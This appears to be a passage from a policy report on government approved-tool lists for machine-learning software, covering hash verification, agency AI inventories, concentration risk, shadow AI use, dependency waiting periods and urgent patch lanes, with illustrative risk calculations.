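Under Lohn's proposal, reviewers could also score their confidence in each component's security and reliability, as Google already did for its own projects. Even without a store of copies, a list of hashes, or file fingerprints, would let teams check their downloads. In 2021, most machine-learning libraries did not check the hashes of the models and datasets they fetched. Those that did often used MD5, an old method that lets an attacker prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. A reviewer could approve the harmless file, and staff could then install the harmful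 one without the hash check detecting the swap.

No published study seems to compare security incidents in offices with and without approved-tool lists. There is better evidence on some of the things a list needs in order to work.

### Do agencies know what they run?

A list should also help after an attack. If a central office knows which teams use LiteLLM, it can warn them within minutes of learning about a hijacked release. It can also negotiate with a supplier for all of those teams. But a list shows only what staff may install, so the office also needs an accurate inventory of what they have installed.

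American audits suggest that many agencies lack a complete and accurate inventory of the AI they use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory left out some uses. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, although the law required one every year, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. GAO also examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

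These inventories list uses of AI, not software packages, so an agency could have a perfect one without knowing which version of PyTorch it runs. But an agency that can't list its AI systems is unlikely to have a good record of the libraries inside them.

The VA offers a closer test, because its approved-tools list also prohibits some products. Auditors working for the VA Office of Inspector General found that the department still had no fully effective, department-wide way to detect and remove prohibited software automatically. They repeated a recommendation from earlier years to fix this. The VA had matched about 95% of its network to the systems that each part supports, but many of the unmatched devices were servers with important or critical functions. The auditors warned that such gaps could slow patching.

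The VA replied that its existing safeguards worked at least as well as a single automated tool. The auditors answered that many of these safeguards had not been running on some specialised and medical systems. A hospital's wound classifier might well be installed on one of those systems. The auditors did not report how much prohibited software they found, so the audit shows that enforcement was weak but not how often staff broke the rules.

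Poor records also reduce a government's bargaining power. GAO could not work out which software products 24 agencies used most, because the agencies' licence data were inconsistent and incomplete. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing said the VA cannot, without complete data, make smart decisions about how many licences to buy.

Better records would help a government negotiate with NVIDIA or a cloud company, perhaps for an SBOM or faster warnings. A free framework has no seller, so the nearest equivalent is to pay engineers to fix it. Agencies could also share what they learn when they buy AI, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended after their reported use of AI more than doubled in a year.

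### What does "approved" mean?

Critics of lists point out that an entry for "LiteLLM" would cover the hijacked release as well as the clean ones. A list can avoid this by approving one version, identified by its hash, but such entries soon go out of date. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links out-of-date dependencies to greater security risk.

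A program could do part of this work by suspending an entry when a public database lists a serious flaw in the approved version, and by moving the repaired version to the front of the review queue. Reviewers would still have to judge the repaired version, but they would not have to notice the flaw themselves.

Staff may also take "approved" to mean "safe", even if the reviewers checked only the licence and ran a vulnerability scanner. Lohn's confidence scores would help if reviewers also explained them in the entry. For the leaf classifier's pretrained model, they might write that the hash matches the maker's, that the file cannot run code when opened, and that nobody has tested the weights for a backdoor. Some staff will still read only the word "approved", which is a reason to use a less reassuring word for components that have passed only basic checks.

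### One flaw for everyone

If a list steers every office to the same library, one flaw can affect them all. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption tool OpenSSL that researchers announced in April 2014. Attackers could use a one-line command to steal private data from websites that used OpenSSL. Only a handful of volunteers built and maintained the tool, but at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites relied on it and were vulnerable.

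Suppose 100 offices can each choose among ten libraries, and each library has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. An average of five offices a year are affected whether ten offices use each library or all 100 use the same one. If the offices are spread evenly across the ten libraries, at least one library has a serious flaw in about 40% of years, and each flaw affects ten offices. If they all use one library, a serious flaw occurs in only 5% of years, but it affects all 100 offices at once. A central response team that could help ten offices might be overwhelmed by 100.

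Concentration is worth this risk only if it leads to better reviews. If reviewers no longer split their time among ten libraries, and this lowered the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2%, the average would fall to two offices a year. Heartbleed shows that better reviews don't follow automatically, since millions of people relied on OpenSSL but few paid to have it checked.

It also shows that software can become this common without a government list. Most offices that build models would probably choose PyTorch anyway, so listing it increases concentration only slightly and may add some scrutiny. The risk would be greater if a list removed a good alternative that people used.

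### Who pays for small projects?

A list can favour large suppliers by accident. NVIDIA has staff who can answer a government questionnaire, but the developers of mpmath, which PyTorch indirectly depends on, may have no time or reason to. If the government rejected every package whose maintainers did not reply, it would have to reject PyTorch too.

The government can do the assessment paperwork itself, as the VA's contractor tried to do for GNU Octave by writing to its developers, but an assessment doesn't fix the problems it finds. Lohn therefore proposed grants for securing machine-learning libraries, datasets and models, and for identifying trustworthy contributors. These grants would also benefit people outside the government. Event-Stream, whose tired developer handed the project to a thief, is an example of why such support is needed.

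### Staff who go around the list

Strict lists may also drive staff to tools that nobody has checked. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all sectors. In Canada, KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI, raising risks* (2025) found that half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools.

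Neither figure shows that lists cause the problem. KPMG also found that only 22% of Canadian public-sector organisations had adopted AI, so many of these people may have had no official tool to use. The surveys also seem to cover mainly chatbots and coding assistants, and they don't measure how many developers install unapproved Python packages.

Many of the people who would get official AI tools already use AI. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Only 18% thought governments were using AI effectively. In countries with clear guidance and support, 91% felt confident using AI, though people can feel confident using an unsafe tool.

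Butler argues that outright bans make unapproved use harder to see, and recommends combining technical limits with approved tools that meet the same need. That seems sensible, but the approved tools also have to arrive in time. Butler calls government approval cycles "often lengthy" without giving a figure, and measurements of approval times are hard to find. This missing data matters because a slow approval process has the same effect as a long waiting period.

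### How long should a new version wait?

A waiting period protects against hijacked releases but leaves known flaws open for longer. A simple formula gives the approximate number of successful attacks per year:

attacks per year ≈ m × p(d) + v × h × d

Here d is the waiting period in days, m is the number of malicious releases the organisation would encounter each year, and p(d) is the share of those releases still undetected after d days. The number of serious flaws found in its software each year is v, and h is the daily chance that an attacker exploits one of them before the organisation patches it.

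The values in this example are invented. Suppose the ministry encounters one malicious release every two years (m = 0.5) and four serious flaws a year (v = 4), and each unpatched flaw has a 0.1% chance of being exploited on any given day (h = 0.001). Suppose also that 5% of malicious releases remain undetected after a week and none after 180 days.

| Wait | From malicious releases | From unpatched flaws | Total per year |
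|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 days | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 4 × 0.001 × 7 = 0.028 | about 0.05 |
| 180 days | 0 | 4 × 0.001 × 180 = 0.72 | 0.72 |

With no wait, the ministry suffers one successful attack every two years. A one-week wait reduces this to about one every 19 years. A six-month wait is worse than no wait, with an attack roughly every 17 months. An approval process that takes six months for every new version would have the same result unless reviewers made an exception for security fixes.

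The formula assumes that a fix is available as soon as a flaw becomes public, that the ministry updates on the day the wait ends, and that all attacks do equal harm, although a hijacked gateway that holds dozens of keys is much worse than a crash in a classifier. The formula also slightly overstates the risk from long waits, because it adds up daily chances as if the same flaw could be exploited twice. A more exact calculation gives 0.66 for 180 days instead of 0.72.

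It also assumes that everyone obeys the wait. If one installation in ten were made without waiting, the ministry's total with a one-week wait would be 0.9 × 0.053 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.1, nearly double the 0.053 if everyone waited.

### How quickly does someone notice a bad release?

The invented 5% is probably too optimistic. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff, an advocate of waiting periods, who found that eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he looked at had a window of less than a week. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes Woodruff as saying that a two-week wait would have stopped nine.

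With Woodruff's figures and the other values unchanged, a one-week wait gives a total of about 0.13 attacks a year and a two-week wait about 0.11. Either wait is much better than none, but the difference between them is too small to matter, since one more case in a sample of ten would change it.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports a similar pattern in a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026. In September 2025, for example, an attacker tricked a developer into giving up a password and hijacked chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which people download more than two billion times a week. The malicious versions were available for only about two hours. Both hijacked LiteLLM releases were available for less than three hours.

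The 0% in the 180-day row is unrealistic because these samples include only attacks that somebody discovered, and a backdoor can stay dormant longer than any reasonable waiting period. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, the attacker first spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust. GitHub warns that waiting does little against such attacks.

Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls this free-riding on less careful users. *On dependency cooldowns* argues that Woodruff's count may not hold once waiting becomes standard.

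Waiting before updating is becoming more common. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and found that only 135 had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026. In July, Dependabot began waiting three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The change has not obviously slowed detection. LiteLLM's staff in October and SafeDep's scanner in November each detected the first malicious version within an hour and a half, though two cases are weak evidence.

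A government list could make waiting easier. Tanaka and colleagues found that seven days was by far the most common wait, and that a warning from a code-checking tool had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. Many developers apparently don't consider a wait until they see such a warning. According to Willison, pip gained a rolling waiting period only in April 2026; before that, users had to set a fixed date and keep changing it. If staff install everything from a central server, the office that runs it can set the wait once for all of them.

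### How quickly do attackers use a known flaw?

The daily risk from an unpatched flaw depends heavily on the flaw and on where the software runs. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count of 100,000 CVEs published in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Spread over a year, that is a daily chance of about 0.00004 per flaw, one twenty-fifth of the invented value.

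With this lower value, a 180-day wait gives a total of 0.029 attacks a year, only slightly more than the 0.026 for a one-week wait. A long delay may therefore do little harm if the flaw is average and the classifier receives no outside data. But even the invented 0.1% a day may be too low for a serious flaw in a server that strangers can reach. The 1.4% will also rise, because attackers often start using a flaw months after it is published.

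VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measured the delay for 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. VulnCheck sells information about such flaws.

| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE appeared | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
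| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

The daily risk therefore falls over time, although the formula assumes it is constant. Attackers began to exploit about 2.4 of these flaws per day in the first month after publication, but only about 0.5 per day over the following eleven months. The first week of waiting is riskier than an average week, and even immediate patching is sometimes too late. But attackers first exploited most of the flaws more than a month after publication, so a ministry that usually patches within two weeks would have patched these before the attacks began.

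It is less clear whether attackers are getting faster. The median delay in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Rapid7's *Accelerating Attack Cycle* (2026), which covers only new high-severity flaws, counted 146 that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

AI has increased the number of flaws that defenders must deal with, but it has not clearly increased the share that attackers exploit. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This supports Lohn's argument for concentrating on the most important components, since no office can treat 100,000 flaws as equally urgent.

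The AI products on VulnCheck's list include LiteLLM, MLflow (which tracks experiments and models), Ray (which spreads work across machines) and Langflow (a tool for building AI agents). VulnCheck does not name the frameworks PyTorch or TensorFlow among them. A review office with little time should therefore probably start with gateways and servers, even though the frameworks have far more code.

### A fast lane for urgent patches

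A government can hold back ordinary updates for a week but install serious security fixes immediately, as Dependabot does by default. In the formula, this removes the risk from unpatched flaws and reduces the total for a one-week wait from 0.053 to 0.025.

An attacker could try to use the fast lane by presenting a hijacked release as an urgent fix. If one malicious release in ten got through this way, the ministry's total would rise to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.07, which is worse than having no fast lane. With these values, the fast lane helps only if fewer than about 6% of malicious releases get into it. The office should therefore open it only when an independent database confirms the flaw and the version that fixes it, not whenever release notes mention security.

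The fast lane matters much more if the normal process is slow. With a 180-day wait and the same one in ten, it lowers the total from 0.72 to 0.05. But developers don't always repair old versions, so the ministry may then have to jump overnight from a six-month-old version to the newest one, and a large jump is more likely to break its classifier.

US civilian agencies now have rules for deciding what is urgent. In June, CISA (2026) ordered them to rank fixes by risk and to put off the less important ones. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* sets out the deadlines:

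| Deadline | Flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in | Attackers already use the flaw, and it gives them total control |
| 3 days | Other high-risk cases, such as a public server that attackers can take over automatically |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases |
| Next upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the risk criteria |

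An agency whose list approves individual versions has to approve the repaired version within the same three days, or its staff must either miss the deadline or install an unapproved version. The order does not bind contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* explains that agencies must check whether their contracts let them meet the deadlines. The order also doesn't cover the Defense Department, whose Iron Bank repository has its own, longer deadlines.

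CISA's catalogue omits many flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck, which runs vulnerable machines as decoys, saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on them, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA also hadn't listed two flaws in Langflow that attackers used to steal credentials. An agency with Langflow on a public server might still have to patch within three days because the server is exposed, but only if it knew the server was there.

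Fast patching can also break things. In November, problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations disrupted email, banking and flights. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the race to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches, though the Trump administration saw no sign that the latest outages were linked. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

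The evidence that haste caused these outages is mixed. Microsoft traced its own partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and months of gradual use had not revealed the problem. But the number of patches alone creates risk. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

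The formula could also include outages. If the ministry installs four urgent patches a year and each has a 1% chance of breaking the classifier, it can expect 0.04 outages a year, more than the 0.025 successful attacks it would still expect with a fast lane. The fast lane is still worthwhile for the ministry, because an afternoon without a leaf classifier does less harm than a stolen master key. The ministry can also try each patch on one machine first and keep the old version ready. An aviation authority might reasonably test for longer, because the failure in November stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.
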